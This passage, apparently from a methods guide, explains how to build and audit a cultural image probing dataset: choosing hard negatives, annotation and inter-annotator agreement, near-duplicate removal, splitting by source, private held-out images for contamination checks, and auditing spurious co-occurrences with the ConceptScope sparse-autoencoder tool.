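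The choice of negatives can change a study's conclusions. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) asked vision-language models whether a picture showed a culture-specific concept. Some of its difficult negatives were concepts from the same category in Wikidata, a public database, such as the tambourine for the thavil, a South Indian drum. Others came from asking a language model for objects with a similar use, appearance and origin. Giving the models a Wikipedia summary of the concept mostly made their answers worse with these difficult negatives, but it helped most models with random negatives from unrelated categories.

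The researchers chose the difficult negatives that another model, PaliGemma, was most likely to get wrong. This makes the test hard but may put PaliGemma and similar models at a disadvantage. If the aim is to compare models, people, or at least a model unrelated to those being compared, should choose the negatives.

### Label the images with people who know the region

*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of 320 papers on cultural datasets, reports that projects use crowd workers for general judgements and specialists, such as historians and archaeologists, for subjects like historical artefacts. In the worked set, most people can recognise a photographed chair, but labelling an old print of a kitchen may require someone who knows the period.

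At least three people should label each image, ticking every one of the 30 concepts they can see, so that concepts that are present but unlabelled aren't counted as absent. If only one person checks each image, they can find mistakes, but you can't measure agreement. For *WAON*, two native speakers each checked half of the 1,870 test images and found 16 errors. Each image was checked only once, so we can't estimate how many errors they missed.

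*CROPE* used annotators whose main language matched the concept's origin. They had to pass a qualification task and could answer "not sure". Each question got three answers, and the researchers discarded the question if at least two people were unsure or there was no consensus. Agreement on the final 1,060 questions was 0.76 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Liu and colleagues argue that discarding disputed images, though convenient, can erase real cultural differences. It also makes the remaining set easier. As in the injera example, it is better to keep every annotator's answer and score the disputed images separately.

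Agreement should take chance into account, especially for rare concepts. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each concept appears in about one in 30 images of the worked set. Two annotators who each tick "teapot" at that rate would agree on 93.6% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 96%, κ is only (0.96 − 0.936)/(1 − 0.936), or about 0.38.

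Agreement is also worth calculating for each label. In *SoS* (2026), three annotators named the culture a picture seemed to show. Their overall agreement was a moderate 0.55, but the scores for the label "other culture" ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. An overall figure for the worked set could likewise hide unreliable labels for a few concepts or one style.

### Remove near-duplicates

Copies of an image make a set look larger than it is and can put the same picture on both sides of a split. Perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code, finds copies that differ only in size or compression. Aubin and colleagues found it unreliable for cropped, flipped or recoloured images, so they added SSCD, a network trained to detect copies, and treated pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 as duplicates. They inspected pairs on both sides of that threshold and found that those above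 it were consistently copies, while those below it were related but different pictures.

Encoders that were not designed for copy detection make more mistakes. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used four methods to find likely duplicates and had people check the 50 top-ranked pairs from each. The pairs were real duplicates in 59% of cases for SigLIP, 49% for Nomic Embed Vision, 33% for CLIP and 2% for perceptual hashing. People should therefore review the flagged pairs, which is manageable for 18,000 images.

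Artworks need additional checks for near-duplicates. Several museums may own impressions of the same woodblock print, with different colours and damage, and a cartoonist may have traced a photograph that is also in the set. Detectors are likely to miss some of these, but catalogue titles and artists' names can help find them.

### Split by source and keep part of the set private

Removing copies doesn't make the remaining images independent. Two photographs from one kitchen share tiles and light, and two drawings by one artist share a way of drawing handles. All images from one artist, household or website should go on the same side of a split. If an artist's work appears on two websites, everything on both sites should stay together. GeoDE's contributors supplied an average of about 14 images each, but Ramaswamy and colleagues describe their split by region and size without saying whether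 they kept each person's pictures together.

Large sources can make this rule impractical. If one museum supplies half of the paintings, all of those paintings have to go on one side. Limiting each source to two images per cell prevents any one source from dominating, since a cell of 20 images must then draw on at least ten sources. The people who select the images can also make them similar. Liu and colleagues had only two people per language choose pictures, so their taste affects every concept in that language.

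The margins above assume that all 20 images in a cell are test images. If researchers also fit probes on the set and use a fifth of it for testing, only four test images remain per cell. They can instead divide the sources into five groups, fit on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. Images used to choose a latent or its threshold also have to be separate from the images used to score it.

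Publishing the images allows future models to train on them. To check for this, the organisers can keep some images private, say four per cell or 3,600 in total, and compare a model's scores on the public and private images. A much higher score on the public images suggests that the model was trained on them. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points if the images were independent, and larger in practice. If the private images come from the web, only their selection and labels are private, since a model may already have trained on the images themselves. New photographs or commissioned drawings that nobody has posted online make a better private set.

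### Audit the set for hidden co-occurrences

Even a carefully matched set will contain unplanned links. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) presents a tool for finding them with a sparse autoencoder. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on a CLIP model's representations of ImageNet images and kept the 3,103 latents that seemed to have a clear meaning. GPT-4o named these from example images for about $7.

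For each class, the tool takes the 20 latents with the highest average activation and tests whether each represents the object itself or something that accompanies it. It covers the part of the image where the latent is active, then shows only that part. Each time, it measures how similar CLIP finds the result to the name of the class:

necessity = average of (similarity of the full image / similarity with the part covered)
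sufficiency = average of (similarity with only the part visible / similarity of the full image)
alignment = (necessity + sufficiency) / 2

In an example for ImageNet's "freight car" class, the full image has a similarity of 0.25. Covering the region of the "freight train" latent lowers it to 0.20, and showing only that region raises it to 0.27. This gives a necessity of 1.25, a sufficiency of 1.08 and an alignment of about 1.17. Latents with high alignment count as targets, and the rest, such as railway tracks and graffiti, count as context. The tool reports a context latent as a bias if its average activation is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context latents. The DINOv3 probe for freight cars mentioned earlier relied partly on the tracks.

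Choi and Lim tested several parts of the method:

- **Detecting concepts.** On six labelled sets, the best latent for each label had an average F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a method based on captions from LLaVA-NeXT. It did worst on textures (0.57) and emotions (0.55).
- **Locating concepts.** On ADE20k, the area under the precision-recall curve for the latents' regions was 0.40, compared with 0.30 for LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps.
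- **Finding known biases.** The researchers took the ten test images that most strongly activated each bias latent and counted how many showed the planted bias. All of them did on two sets that other methods had also solved. On NICO++, a harder set, the share was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

The first result somewhat overstates how well the tool would work in an audit for unknown links, because the researchers chose the latent and its threshold using labelled images, which such an audit would not have. The tool can still produce a list of suspected links. In ImageNet, for example, it linked "bridegroom" to East Asian settings and showed that about 75% of the leatherback turtle images were taken on beaches.

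Researchers should also run the tool on the negatives in a probing set, because it reports latents that are unusually active within a class, and some of these won't help a probe tell the classes apart. A table that appears equally often with teapots and kettles, for example, is not a problem. Suppose the tool flags tablecloths in the European images, and people count them in 70 of 100 teapot pictures and 15 of 100 matched negatives. A probe that detected only tablecloths would be right 77.5% of the time, or (70 + 85)/200, so the researchers should replace pictures until tablecloths are equally common in both groups.

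The audit becomes circular if its encoder is related to the model under test. Choi and Lim acknowledge that the tool can find only what CLIP represents. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two glazes, an audit with CLIP can't reveal that one of them appears mainly on teapots, although DINOv3 might use it. When CLIP is also the model under test, the audit and the test may share mistakes.

Choi and Lim offer two pieces of evidence that CLIP's biases have little effect on how the tool sorts latents. First, they pasted albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The ocean versions had a higher CLIP similarity to the word "albatross", but the alignment score classified both backgrounds as context. Second, they recalculated the scores with three CLIP models trained on different data, and the classifications agreed closely (κ = 0.875). But all three models learned by matching web images to text, so they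 may have the same blind spots. The agreement also covers only how latents are sorted, so it provides little evidence about concepts that have no latent.

The autoencoder was also trained on ImageNet, so it may miss things that matter in prints or cartoons. Choi and Lim recommend training a new one for images that differ greatly from ImageNet. For the worked set, a sensible audit would use two encoders of different types, neither closely related to the model under test, and include some checks without an encoder. People can list everything they see besides the concept in a few hundred randomly chosen positives and negatives. A simple classifier can also be trained to predict the concept from only the file size, image dimensions and source. If it succeeds, the concept is linked in the set to something unrelated to what the pictures show.

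### Document the release

The NeurIPS conference's checklist for authors, which Choi and Lim include with their paper, asks about licences, consent, instructions to workers and pay. A probing set needs some further details so that others can judge what a score on it means. A release should document:

- the question, the planned comparisons and the definition of each concept, with its boundary cases;
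- the source, maker, date, place and licence of each image, and any consent from contributors;
- the search terms and languages, any models used to select images, and how many images people rejected and why;
- the number of images in each cell, and whether empty cells reflect combinations that don't exist or a failed search;
- who the annotators were, their instructions and pay, each person's labels, and agreement by concept, style and region;
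- the method and threshold for finding duplicates, and a source identifier for every image so that others can make their own splits;
- the size of the private portion and how to have a model scored on it;
- the co-occurrences that remain after the audit, and which encoders the audit used.
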